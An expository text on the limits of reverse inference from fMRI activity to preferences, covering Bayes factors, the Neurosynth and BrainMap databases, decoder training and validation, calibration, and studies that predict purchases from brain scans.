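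Researchers also disagree about what counts as reward. It might mean winning money, drinking juice or seeing an attractive face, and one person might classify a study as reward while another classifies it as learning or emotion. These choices could raise or lower the factor. The calculation also depends on only 27 reward studies with activity. If the studies are treated as independent, sampling error alone is compatible with a factor anywhere from about 6 to 13. The researchers who made the estimate called its assumptions liberal and thought that outside the laboratory, accumbens activity might be a much poorer guide to whether someone likes something.

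### From "reward" to "prefers chocolate"

Even if the factor of 9 were exactly right, we could not use it to work out which snack the volunteer wants, because it concerns whether a task involved reward. If she is hungry, she probably finds both the chocolate and the pretzels rewarding. A researcher could be 90% sure that a reward process occurred each time she saw a snack and still have no idea which one she would take.

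To compare the snacks, the researcher needs a different Bayes factor:

P(stronger response to chocolate | she prefers chocolate) / P(stronger response to chocolate | she prefers pretzels)

BrainMap can't supply either of these probabilities, because its entries record where groups of people showed activity in a task, not which item each person liked better. Estimating them requires recording brain activity and choices from the same people. Suppose a researcher did this and found that the accumbens responded more strongly to the preferred snack in 60% of pairs, whichever snack that was. The factor would be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which would turn even odds into a probability of 0.60. The BrainMap counts don't rule out a probability that low.

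The word "reward" is also too broad to show which snack the volunteer prefers, because it can include the prediction errors that Hare and colleagues found in the ventral striatum. If the chocolate was a pleasant surprise and the pretzels weren't, the inference from activity to reward could be correct even though the volunteer prefers the pretzels.

Consumer researchers have had the same problem with other regions. Cao and Reimann (2020), in *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, reviewed more than 50 fMRI articles and found that researchers had interpreted activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, as negative feeling in one study, social influence in another and desire for a reward in a third. Insula activity is of little use for working out what someone prefers if it can mean either dislike or desire. Researchers had also interpreted activity in the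 medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC, as reward, pleasantness, thinking about oneself and thinking about other people.

### What Neurosynth can estimate

BrainMap relies on people to read and classify each paper, so it hasn't kept up with the growing literature. Neurosynth, a free website that Yarkoni and colleagues introduced in 2011, automates this work. According to Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its software extracts the coordinates of activity from published papers and tags each paper with its most frequent words. For a word such as "reward", it divides the papers into those that use it often and those that don't, then compares how frequently the two groups report activity at each point in the brain. By 2020, the database covered more than 14,000 papers.

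Cao and Reimann give the example of a researcher who shows people packages with attractive or average-looking models on them, finds more vmPFC activity for the attractive models, and wants to conclude that people find those packages more rewarding. For that spot in the vmPFC, the posterior probability in Neurosynth was 0.70 for "reward", 0.79 for "mentalizing" (working out what other people are thinking), and 0.84 for "autobiographical memory". The activity may reflect reward, but it could also have come from people wondering about the models or remembering someone they knew.

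These figures are easy to misread because Neurosynth assigns every word a prior of 0.5. A posterior of 0.70 therefore amounts to a Bayes factor of about 2.3, the same as Poldrack's figure for Broca's area and language. The shared prior is a convention that makes words comparable, but it is far from the actual frequency of most of them. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, report that "pain" appears in only 3.5% of the studies and "memory" in 16%. With a prior of 3.5%, a factor of 2.3 would raise the probability to only about 8%. Even a word's actual frequency would be a doubtful prior for a volunteer choosing snacks, because it depends on what scientists like to study and the volunteer's task is not drawn at random from their studies.

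Neurosynth estimates how strongly the use of a word in papers is associated with reported activity at a location in the brain. For broad topics such as language or emotion, its developers say that the results agree reasonably well with more careful analyses. But the software can't distinguish an increase in activity from a decrease, which is a serious limitation for studying preference. If vmPFC activity fell when people saw a food they hated, a paper reporting the drop would count the same as one reporting a rise for a food they loved. The software is also only about 80% accurate at identifying which of two standard coordinate systems a paper used, and the developers advise against strong conclusions about precise locations. This makes it hard to benefit from the greater selectivity of small regions. The developers accept that researchers' expectations also bias the results, though they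 see this as a problem for the whole field.

Neurosynth's developers renamed its "reverse inference" maps "association test" maps and called the old name a mistake, because the maps show z-scores. A z-score measures the strength of the evidence that a word and a brain location are associated, so even a weak association can have a large z-score if there are enough papers.

This difference was central to a dispute that Calzavarini and Cevolani describe. In 2015, two neuroscientists used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is selective for pain. They had compared the z-scores for pain with those for other words and found that pain scored highest. Yarkoni, in *Still not selective*, objected that a reverse inference requires the probability of a term given the activity, and they hadn't compared those probabilities. He thought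 that we can infer almost nothing about whether anyone was in pain from activity there in a particular study. Calzavarini and Cevolani find this too pessimistic, since researchers have barely begun to discuss how to compare rival explanations. But Yarkoni's narrower point about z-scores seems right, and it applies equally to a claim that some region is "significantly associated with reward".

A larger database would not fix the imprecise vocabulary used to label studies. In 2005, BrainMap's scheme for cognition had headings such as attention, language, memory and reasoning, with a few subdivisions. Neurosynth has around 3,000 terms, but these are words that happened to appear in papers, and *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile* notes that they include "relied" and "greater extent". Neurosynth's developers say it has difficulty distinguishing narrow ideas from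 broad ones, such as disgust from negative emotion. Distinguishing a preference for one snack over another from reward in general is even harder.

Poldrack argued that powerful reverse inference would have to wait for a detailed "cognitive ontology", an agreed list of mental processes and how they relate. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) compares the situation with molecular biology, where databases let two researchers check that they are talking about the same protein. Psychologists have no similar way to check that they mean the same thing by "working memory", let alone "liking". The paper also notes that scientists often name a task after the process it is meant to measure, which hides the possibility that it measures something else. A "reward task" may involve attention, surprise and the effort of deciding as well as reward.

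### Can the inference be rescued?

Philosophers and psychologists have offered several replies to Poldrack. The most useful is that researchers know what task a person is doing when they make a reverse inference. In 2014, Hutzler argued that all the probabilities should be conditional on that task. Cao and Reimann describe a thought experiment in which people see written words and the fusiform gyrus becomes active. This region also responds to faces, but the experiment included none, so the researcher can set that explanation aside. Activity in a region that responds to many things can therefore still be quite informative within one task.

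In *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, Klein gives a valid argument for inferring a region's function from its activity. If a region performs a certain function in a certain context, and it is active in that context now, it is performing that function now. He compares a brain region to a piston in a truck, which normally drives the wheels but helps to slow them during engine braking. Someone who knows which mode the engine is in can tell what the piston is doing. But it is hard to know when two contexts are the same. Klein notes that researchers who scanned people looking at faces and houses disagreed about whether these were two tasks or two versions of one, and so interpreted similar results differently.

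Restricting the task doesn't always strengthen an inference about reward. Most of the 1,283 studies behind the low rate of 0.046 presumably had nothing to do with choosing or wanting things. In a snack experiment, the likely alternatives to liking are surprise, attention and the memory of having eaten something before, and these may activate the accumbens or the vmPFC much more often than a grammar exercise does. If these alternatives activated the accumbens 20% of the time, and liking the snack activated it 40% of the time, the factor would be 2 rather than 9. Hutzler is right that the general figure shouldn't be used, but the figure for a specific task could be lower.

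The philosopher Edouard Machery (2014) objects to the use of posteriors. As Calzavarini and Cevolani summarise his proposal, researchers should ask only which hypothesis makes the activity more likely, which avoids choosing a prior. This is a sensible way to report evidence, because people with different priors can then draw their own conclusions. But it doesn't make a region more selective, and the result depends on which hypotheses are compared. For example, accumbens activity may strongly favour reward over reading but barely favour it over surprise.

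Someone who has to act on the result also needs to know how probable the hypothesis is, and the hypothesis with the strongest evidence isn't always the most probable. If the prior probability of reward is 0.1, accumbens activity raises it to 0.50. Activity in Broca's area is much weaker evidence for language, but with a prior of 0.5, it raises the probability of language to 0.69.

Poldrack suggests raising the prior with evidence from behaviour. He cites a study of moral dilemmas in which researchers inferred emotion from brain activity, and supported the inference by showing that people took longer to approve of actions such as pushing someone off a bridge. Behavioural evidence helps when behaviour and brain activity are both indirect signs of something else. For preference, the obvious behavioural evidence is the person's own rating. If her rating already makes it 90% likely that she prefers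 chocolate, a brain signal with a factor of 2.3 raises that to 95%, so most of the evidence comes from the rating.

Another reply is to analyse networks of regions, because a particular combination may be more selective than any of its members. Klein recommends this, as do Glymour and Hanson (2016), and Poldrack had suggested it earlier. If the vmPFC and the accumbens provided independent evidence of reward, their factors of 2.3 and 9 would multiply to about 21, which is strong by Jeffreys's standard. But if surprise or attention tends to activate both regions, their evidence overlaps and the true figure is lower. Calculating it would require measuring how often the two are active together with and without reward.

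Del Pinal and Nathan go further and argue that researchers can overcome the problem by using decoders. Weiskopf disagrees in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, and distinguishes two aims that people often confuse. One is to show that activity indicates a process because the region's function is to produce that process. The other is only to find a reliable marker, as a doctor might use a blood test without assuming that the substance it measures causes the disease. A decoder can succeed as a marker without showing what any region does. This is a shortcoming for a scientist trying to explain choice, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to predict it.

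The psychologist Cathy Price and the neuroscientist Karl Friston take a different approach, which is to describe what a region does in terms general enough to cover everything that activates it. They suggested "sensorimotor integration" for one part of the fusiform gyrus. The inference then becomes certain, but Klein objects that the conclusion is so vague that hardly any theory could conflict with it. The same problem would arise if researchers decided that the accumbens responds to "whatever matters to the person". Activity would then reliably show that the chocolate mattered to the volunteer, but not whether it mattered because she wanted it or because she was on a diet.

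Calzavarini and Cevolani defend reverse inference by asking what researchers use it for. They treat it as abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising fact to something that would explain it. In the strong form of abduction, a researcher accepts the best available explanation as true, or at least as well supported. One danger is that even the best available explanation may be bad if nobody has thought of the right one. In the weak form, the researcher only picks out an explanation worth testing.

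The weak form has led to some interesting ideas. Pauli and colleagues (2016) used Neurosynth to divide the striatum into five zones and found that one of them, at the back of the caudate, was associated with working memory and arithmetic, which most researchers had attributed to the cortex. As expected, the ventral striatum was associated with words to do with reward, but these included "losses" and "craving" as well as "rewards", so this result doesn't tie the region specifically to liking. Poldrack (2011), in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, considers reverse inference very useful for generating hypotheses, especially when researchers base it on data instead of an informal reading of the literature.

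For a company testing a new wrapper, accumbens activity could be a reason to run a proper trial, but it could not replace one. Poldrack's objection to treating the activity itself as proof of liking still holds after all of these replies, because none of them establishes how much more often the region responds strongly to the item a person would choose than to the one she would reject in the task at hand. To find this out, a researcher has to record people's choices along with their brain activity, and can then train a decoder on those choices directly.

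## Training a decoder on whole patterns of activity

A decoder combines the voxels in whatever way best separates the snacks the volunteer took from the ones she left. It does not require a theory of what the vmPFC or the accumbens does, and it can use decreases in activity as well as increases.

Researchers call this multivariate pattern analysis because it treats the voxels jointly instead of averaging them. If half the voxels in a region respond more to chocolate and the other half more to pretzels, the region's average may be the same for both. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes a 2001 experiment in which researchers could tell from patterns of activity whether people were looking at faces, even after leaving out the area that others had thought specialised in faces.

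### From scans to a prediction

The researcher first reduces the response to each snack to one number per voxel, using a regression much like the one for finding value signals but with a separate term for each snack. A voxel's coefficient for chocolate estimates how strongly that voxel responded to chocolate.

The researcher then decides which voxels to use. They might use the whole brain, a region defined by an anatomical atlas, such as the vmPFC, or only the voxels whose activity varied with the volunteer's choices in the training data.

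Next comes the model. In a common version, each voxel gets a weight b, and a snack's score is the weighted sum of its voxel responses x:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

P(chocolate over pretzels) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score for chocolate − score for pretzels))

This is the same logistic curve that economists use to work out values from choices, but here the values come from the scan. Suppose there are only two voxels, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5. If their responses are 1.2 and 0.4 to chocolate, and 0.7 and 0.9 to pretzels, chocolate scores 0.76 and pretzels score 0.11. The difference is 0.65, so the model gives chocolate a probability of about 66% of being chosen.

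A computer finds the weights by making the volunteer's actual choices as probable as possible. With more voxels than choices, this leads to overfitting, so researchers add a penalty for large weights, and the computer minimises:

−Σ log P(the choice she made) + λ Σ b²

When λ is zero, the model can fit noise in the data. A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero, so a voxel keeps a large weight only if it helps predict many choices. Penalising the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares sets many of them to exactly zero. To predict a bid instead of a choice, the researcher can use an ordinary regression with the same kind of penalty.

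The last step is to test the decoder on data that wasn't used to train it. The researcher can hold out snacks, people, or whole sites. Holding out sites tests whether the decoder still works with a different scanner and laboratory. The researcher also has to choose λ using only the training data, because trying twenty values and reporting the one with the best test score fits the decoder to the test data.

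*Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) recommends holding out whole blocks of correlated data, such as a complete scanning run, because scans taken close together can share noise. It also recommends using many random splits rather than leaving out one case at a time, and warns that the resulting accuracy estimate is very uncertain. If a decoder gets 70% of 50 independent test choices right, for example, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 57% to 83%.

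### Reverse inference with a measured error rate

A researcher using a decoder still infers a mental state from brain activity, which is what Poldrack criticised, but testing the decoder measures how often the inference is right. If a decoder identifies the preferred snack 80% of the time, whichever snack that is, its prediction has a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The researcher gets this number from choices in the task itself, without relying on published studies of "reward".

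In *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States*, Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009) trained a classifier to identify which of eight tasks a person was doing, using scans of other people. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. According to slides from the Poldrack Lab, the data came from 130 people, and the classifier used about 215,000 voxels. The slides also show that it still scored 50.8% with only the voxels where activity had fallen, so decreases in activity carried a lot of information about the task.

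The same slides describe a larger attempt with 26 tasks and 338 people, in which whole-brain accuracy was 47%. If the tasks were equally common, guessing would have scored about 4%, so this is arguably the better performance, even though the classifier was wrong more often than right. An accuracy figure therefore makes sense only alongside the list of possible tasks. A classifier can also choose only from its list, so if a volunteer ignored the task and daydreamed, the eight-task classifier would still return one of its eight tasks.

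Preference decoders have the same limitation. A decoder will usually do better at telling chocolate from sardines than at telling two similar chocolates apart, so a researcher can raise its accuracy just by testing it on pairs in which the volunteer strongly prefers one item. Any two snacks are compared in the same task and on the same screen, whereas rhyming and reading can differ in what people see, what they do with their hands and how hard they have to think, which gives a classifier many more differences to use.

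### Decoding without a list of alternatives

Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, tried to remove the short list. Their model learned 200 topics from about 11,400 studies in the Neurosynth database. Each topic links a location in the brain to a set of words that tend to appear together, so the model can identify which topics fit a brain image and rank the associated words. About half of the topics were clearly interpretable, including one linking reward to the ventral striatum and another linking valuation to the vmPFC.

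To test the model, the researchers had it rank 1,000 common terms for each of 300 images that people had labelled by hand. The median rank of the human label was 220. When they shuffled the labels, the median averaged 442 and never fell below 384. The model clearly extracts some information from the images, but a median rank of 220 is far from mind reading.

One of the model's failures involved reward. In a gambling task from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study, people guess whether a hidden number is above or below five and win or lose money. When Rubin and colleagues gave their model the difference in activity between wins and losses, its top terms included "visual" and "working memory". They think the model was probably right, because the task seems to have affected more than reward processing. That is plausible for this image, which showed strong activity in visual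 areas. But using this defence generally would make the model very hard to refute, because any mismatch could be blamed on the human label.

The model also lets researchers state their expectations in advance, as a prior. When Rubin and colleagues set the prior to favor reward, "monetary" and "anticipation" rose towards the top of the list for the same image. A prior should have this effect, but readers therefore have to know what the researcher assumed. The outputs aren't probabilities, because the units of brain images vary from study to study.

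In *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022), Menuet, Meudec and colleagues used complete activity maps instead of published coordinates. They trained neural networks on tens of thousands of maps from a public repository to identify the mental processes that unseen studies had investigated. Such a decoder could help establish that a task involves reward, but identifying which of two rewards someone prefers requires a much finer distinction.

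### A signature of reward

A brain signature, a fixed set of voxel weights that any laboratory can apply to its own scans, falls between these broad decoders and one trained on a single volunteer. In *A multivariate brain signature for reward*, Speer and colleagues (2023) trained one on scans of 39 people doing a task in which a quick button press wins money or avoids losing it. The model learned to predict whether someone had just won €5, lost €5 or neither. To compare two conditions in the same person, the researchers multiply each voxel's response by its weight, add up the results for each condition, and see which total is higher.

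The signature distinguished wins from losses with 92% accuracy in the original task. It was also 92% accurate (eleven out of twelve people) in a small sample that did another version of the task on a different scanner. Accuracy fell to 73% in 1,084 people who did the Connectome gambling task.

Rubin and colleagues' model associated this same task with vision and working memory. The two results are compatible because the signature was used only to identify which of two conditions was the win, while the other model was used to select from 1,000 terms. A pattern can contain enough information about reward for the easier problem but far too little for the harder one.

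Speer and colleagues also checked whether the signature responded to things other than money. It distinguished success from failure when no money was at stake, again with 92% accuracy, and its score didn't differ between disgusting and neutral pictures. But the score rose when people looked at faces with either positive or negative expressions. The researchers suggest that the signature may reflect information seeking during passive viewing, and they cite earlier work on morbid curiosity. A high score while someone watches an advertisement could therefore reflect curiosity rather than liking.

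The signature's most important weakness for reading preferences is that it separates good outcomes from bad ones much better than it separates degrees of good. In the sample of twelve, it couldn't reliably distinguish a large win from a small one, or a win from a neutral outcome, though the sample may have been too small to show a modest difference. Someone choosing between chocolate and pretzels is comparing two good outcomes, so 92% accuracy at telling wins from losses is little evidence that the signature could predict the choice.

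*A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain* (2023) describes a signature that is meant to track pleasure itself. According to lead researcher Kragel, the training data came from 28 studies, and the aim was to separate pleasure from the motivation and learning that usually accompany reward. The signature responded to pleasant tastes and humour, and its response weakened under naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. The drug result is useful because it comes from intervening on a system that scientists connect with pleasure. But it still concerns whether a person is enjoying something, not which of two enjoyable things she would choose.

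### How a decoder can mislead

The largest errors come from using the test data to help choose voxels. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated this in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) with scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In some runs, people judged whether the object was animate, and in others whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the runs to find voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions, and only then split the data. They trained a decoder on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with more than 90% accuracy.

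They then ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results, because they had selected voxels that happened to behave alike in the training and test runs. When the researchers chose voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the kind of judgement.

This mistake, or a similar one, was common. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 57 contained at least one analysis that used the same data for selection and testing. They didn't conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, because the distortion may be small and the main claim may not depend on it. A researcher can check a decoder by shuffling the participants' choices and repeating the whole procedure, including voxel selection. If the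 average score stays well above 50%, information is leaking from the test data.

A decoder can also pass that check without detecting value if the test uses repeat showings of snacks from the training data and the decoder identifies each snack. To detect this, the researcher can label a random half of the snacks "liked", giving every showing of a snack the same label. If the decoder learns to predict these random labels as well as the real ones, it is identifying snacks.

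Testing on new snacks solves that problem, but it doesn't remove variables that correlate with value across snacks. If our volunteer likes familiar brands, a decoder that detects familiarity will also predict her choices of new snacks. If she likes sweets, a decoder may only need to detect brightly coloured wrappers. Koyejo and Poldrack note in *Decoding Cognitive Processes from Functional MRI* that even careful experiments often capture several mental processes at once. Researchers can separate value from these variables, for instance by testing the decoder on pairs with equally familiar brands and similar wrappers. They can also show the same pictures to two people, one who prefers chocolate and one who prefers pretzels. A decoder that responds only to the wrapper must get one of them wrong. Another test is to feed the volunteer chocolate until she is tired of it, as researchers did with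 monkeys and juice.

Speer and colleagues took one such precaution when they built their reward signature. Wins and losses both matter more to people than neutral outcomes do, so the researchers kept only voxels whose activity followed the order from loss to neutral to win more closely than it followed whether anything was at stake. They selected these voxels within each training set, which avoided circularity.

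Finally, a decoder may work well in one laboratory and poorly elsewhere. In 2017, Rubin and colleagues saw little evidence that classifiers trained to recognise specific states would work at new sites, with new designs or in different populations. The reward signature did transfer, but its accuracy fell from 92% to 73% on the gambling task. The task's unequal stakes, with wins of $1 and losses of $0.50, could have lowered accuracy. So could averaging the scans over blocks in which most trials, but not all, had the same outcome. A company that wants to use a decoder on shampoo should therefore ask how well it has worked on shampoo, or at least on something that wasn't in the training data.

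### Decodable information and what the brain uses

Suppose a decoder passes all these tests and predicts choices from activity in the vmPFC. Concluding that the vmPFC represents value, and that the decoder is reading that representation, relies on an assumption that Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum and argue is false. The dictum states that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information.

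The rationale for the dictum is that if the brain stores information in patterns of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to read it. A neuron can add up weighted inputs, much as a linear decoder does, so many researchers assume that the brain can use any information a linear decoder can extract. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

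Their best examples come from vision, where scientists have good independent evidence of what each region does. Most cells in area V5, which specialises in motion, respond to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex (V1). Yet one fMRI study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5. A failure to decode can also mislead. Recordings from individual neurons in macaques show that certain regions strongly represent the identity of faces, but an fMRI decoder could not recover identity from those regions. By the same reasoning, a higher accuracy in the accumbens than in the vmPFC wouldn't show that the accumbens is where the brain represents value.

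If decoded information predicts behaviour, that is some evidence that the brain uses it, but not conclusive evidence. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, two visual regions contained information about the shapes people saw, but in one of them the information was present only when people answered correctly, which suggests that they were using it. Still, information can correlate with behaviour because it resembles, or feeds into, whatever the brain does use. For stronger evidence, Ritchie and colleagues want a psychological model that connects the structure of the activity to behaviour. For instance, when people categorise objects, they respond faster to those whose activity patterns lie further from the decoder's boundary between categories, as a standard model of decisions predicts. The equivalent for snacks would be that the volunteer takes longest to choose between two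 with nearly equal decoded scores.

A decoder can still be a reliable marker, which is all that prediction requires. Ritchie and colleagues compare decoding with brain–machine interfaces, which turn neural activity into movements of a cursor or an artificial limb. Engineers judge these by whether the cursor goes where the user wants, and needn't claim that the software works as the brain does. The argument matters much more for claims that a decoder has found what a person "really" values, since the decoder may be using something that plays no part in that person's valuation. It also matters somewhat for prediction, because a decoder that relies on a by-product of value will fail when the two are no longer correlated.

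### Two decoders with the same accuracy

Suppose decoders A and B each predict the volunteer's choices in 100 pairs of snacks, and each gets 70 right. Decoder A gives the snack it predicts a probability of 70% in every pair. Decoder B gives the snack it predicts a probability of 90% in fifty pairs and gets 45 of them right. In the other fifty, it gives both snacks a probability of 50%, picks one at random, and gets 25 right.

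Both decoders are calibrated, but they differ in resolution, which is how well a decoder's probabilities separate cases with different outcomes. Decoder B's probabilities show which of its predictions to trust, so a researcher could accept its answers for the fifty pairs where it is confident and ask the volunteer about the rest.

The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, captures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. When each snack in a pair is equally likely to be the preferred one, it breaks down as:

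Brier score = 0.25 + miscalibration − resolution

| Decoder | Probability for its favourite | Correct out of 100 | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% in every pair | 70 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% in 50 pairs, 50% in 50 | 70 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| C | 99% in every pair | 70 | 0.084 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Decoder C predicts the same choices as A but is far too confident. It picks the right snack in 70 pairs, yet its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering "50%" every time. Decoders with many voxels and too weak a penalty tend to be overconfident, because fitting the training choices perfectly pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 100%. With enough held-out choices, a researcher can easily correct this by finding that "99%" has meant 70% and relabelling it, which turns C into A. Relabelling can't produce B from A, because A's probabilities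 don't show which pairs are easier.

Checking calibration takes more data than checking accuracy, because the researcher has to count successes separately at each level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated decoder that makes ten predictions at 90% confidence will still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

Calibration can also disappear when the setting changes. For example, a decoder might be trained on products that people buy half the time, then used on products that they buy 30% of the time. If the brain responses to bought and rejected products look the same as before, a forecast of 70% should now be 50%.

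## Predicting a person's purchases and food choices from fMRI

Researchers have used fMRI to predict what individual people will buy or eat, typically getting 60 to 70% of choices right when guessing would get 50%. This shows that the scans contain information about preference, but they may not be useful, because a person's ratings or past choices might predict the same choices better. One experiment collected scans, ratings and records of past choices.

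### Eighty products at a quarter of the price

Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, scanned 26 people while they shopped. In each of two sessions, participants got $20 to spend and saw 40 products twice, including DVDs, board games, headphones and Godiva chocolate. Each product appeared alone for four seconds, then with its price for another four, and participants then had four seconds to choose whether to buy it. The experimenters picked one choice from each session at random and, if it was a yes, charged the participant the listed price and shipped the product. They set prices at a quarter of retail to encourage buying, but participants still bought only about 30% of the products.

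The researchers measured activity in three regions, each at the moment when they expected it to matter. They measured the nucleus accumbens while the product was on screen alone, and the medial prefrontal cortex (MPFC) and right insula after the price appeared. The MPFC spot they measured falls within what others call the vmPFC. Accumbens activity was higher for products that people later said they wanted. MPFC activity rose with the gap between what a person said she would pay and the price on the screen. In a further experiment with eight men, the researchers delayed the price by four seconds and the MPFC response also came later, so it seems to depend on the price.

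The insula result is harder to interpret because insula activity was lower before purchases than before refusals, but didn't significantly follow the gap between the price and what people said they would pay. According to the paper's abstract, excessive prices activated the insula, which would fit the idea that people feel a "pain of paying". But the data establish only the difference between purchases and refusals, and interpreting that difference as pain is a reverse inference.

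The researchers tested how well the three signals predicted purchases, using only the first showing of each product. They discarded refusals at random until each person had as many refusals as purchases, which left 1,150 choices. The model correctly predicted 60% of the choices they had held out for testing.

Because the researchers balanced the two classes, 60% accuracy is better than guessing, but real shoppers refuse most of what they see. If the model is equally accurate for purchases and refusals, its prediction has a Bayes factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. For a product from the original mix, a prediction of "buy" raises the probability of a purchase from 30% to 39%, and a prediction of "refuse" lowers it to 22%. Both probabilities are below 50%, so someone with only these predictions would do no better than by always guessing "refuse".

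The 60% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers kept the right insula and dropped the left after checking which one separated purchases from refusals in the same data. This is a mild form of the circularity that Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned about. It probably matters little here, because they had predicted the regions and timing in advance.

### Ratings, earlier choices and popularity

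After the scan, the volunteers rated how much they wanted each product and said what percentage of the retail price they would pay. Knutson and colleagues then compared how well the ratings and the brain activity explained the purchases. They measured this with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that gives every product the same overall probability of purchase and approaches 1 for one that explains the choices perfectly. The second column below comes from a supplementary analysis that also included the product's price.

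| Predictors | Pseudo-R² | Pseudo-R² with price added |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ratings nor brain activity | – | 0.081 |
| Brain activity | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Ratings | 0.528 | 0.532 |
| Ratings and brain activity | 0.533 | 0.538 |

The ratings predicted about five times as well as brain activity in the main analysis, but this comparison understates their advantage. Every model in the table also adjusts for how much each person tends to buy. A model with only that adjustment and the price scores 0.081. Adding brain activity raises the score by 0.025, while adding the ratings raises it by 0.451, or 18 times as much.

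Knutson and colleagues emphasise that brain activity predicted purchases "above and beyond" the ratings. A measure of fit that penalises extra variables supports this claim, but the fit improved only from 0.528 to 0.533. The analysis also counted both showings of each product as separate observations, although people nearly always gave the same answer twice, so the evidence for the gain is weaker than the published significance levels suggest. The researchers left the ratings out of their test on unseen choices, so that test didn't measure the gain.

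The researchers had a good reason to leave out these ratings, since people gave them after making their choices. A volunteer who has just agreed to buy some headphones may rate them more highly to be consistent, or remember the price when she says what she would pay. The figure of 0.528 is therefore probably higher than it would have been if the researchers had asked for the ratings first, but it would have to be far lower to match the brain data. The researchers later asked 20 of the volunteers how familiar they were with each product, a question about neither liking nor money. With the same adjustment for individual buying habits, these answers gave a pseudo-R² of 0.158, and adding brain activity raised it to 0.175.

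Some later accounts get this comparison backwards. *Implicit IAT Measures and Neurophysiological fNIRS Markers in Response to High-Engagement Advertising* (2023), for instance, cites the experiment as showing that brain activity predicted purchases more accurately than subjective ratings alone. In the experiment, ratings and brain activity combined were more accurate than ratings alone, by 0.005.

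People saw each product twice, so their first choice can be used to predict their second. They bought 87% of the products they had bought the first time and refused 95% of those they had refused. With a purchase rate of 30%, about 93% of choices were the same both times. A fair comparison with the brain data should count purchases and refusals equally. On that measure, the first choice predicted the second with 91% accuracy, compared with 60% for the brain data. Both showings took place in the same session, so some volunteers may have remembered their answers, and agreement would probably be lower a month later. But it would have to fall below 60% for the scan to be the better predictor.

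We can also predict purchases without any information about the shopper. Knutson and colleagues list how often people bought each product, from 71% of the time for a USB drive to 4% for a book about a university. A simple rule is to predict that everyone buys the products with above-average sales and refuses the rest. By our calculation from that list, this rule gets 70% of purchases and 58% of refusals right, or 64% if both count equally. These figures are too high because the sales data include the choices we are trying to predict. A rough correction lowers the rule's accuracy to around 60%, which is what the brain data achieved. Brain activity might still distinguish one shopper from another, which popularity can't, but the published accuracy figure doesn't show whether it did.

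### More voxels, and new shoppers

Averaging three small regions discards nearly everything the scanner records, so a decoder that uses more of the data might do better. Grosenick, Greer and Knutson (2008), in *Interpretable Classifiers for fMRI Improve Prediction of Purchases*, reanalyzed the shopping data with machine-learning classifiers, still using regions they had chosen beforehand. Grosenick, Klingenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Interpretable Whole-Brain Prediction Analysis with GraphNet*, used the whole brain. They had 186,410 numbers for each choice (26,630 voxels at seven moments in each trial) but only 1,882 choices, from 25 of the volunteers.

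With about a hundred times as many numbers as choices, the penalty on the weights does a lot of the work. GraphNet, the method they developed, combines two:

penalty = λ₁ Σ |bᵢ| + λ₂ Σ (bᵢ − bⱼ)²

The first sum penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which leaves most voxels with no weight. The second covers pairs of neighbouring voxels and discourages large differences between their weights. This second penalty reflects the assumption that useful information in the brain comes in patches a few voxels wide. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because the surviving weights form visible clusters. The clusters included the accumbens and MPFC, as in the original analysis, and the posterior cingulate cortex, which the original model left out.

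Grosenick and colleagues trained nine methods, including several versions of GraphNet, on some of the volunteers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 74.5%, again with balanced classes. They point out that such scores tend to be too high. Their most elaborate version had 81,000 possible combinations of settings, and choosing the combination that scores best on held-out volunteers partly fits the model to those volunteers.

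They therefore ran a stricter test using data that had not been used to build the models. It came from 17 different people who had done the same task more than three years later with different products. Accuracy ranged from 58.4% to 69.8%, depending on the method and on how many volunteers at a time the researchers had held out when tuning it.

People are likely to quote the top figure, but nobody could have known beforehand which method would achieve it. A researcher who had picked the method that scored best on the original volunteers would have got between 65% and 69% on the new ones. The test included only 322 choices, so sampling error adds at least another five percentage points of uncertainty either way. Still, every version beat chance, which is good evidence that some of the brain activity that distinguishes wanted from unwanted products is similar across people, and that a decoder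 can detect it with new shoppers and new products.

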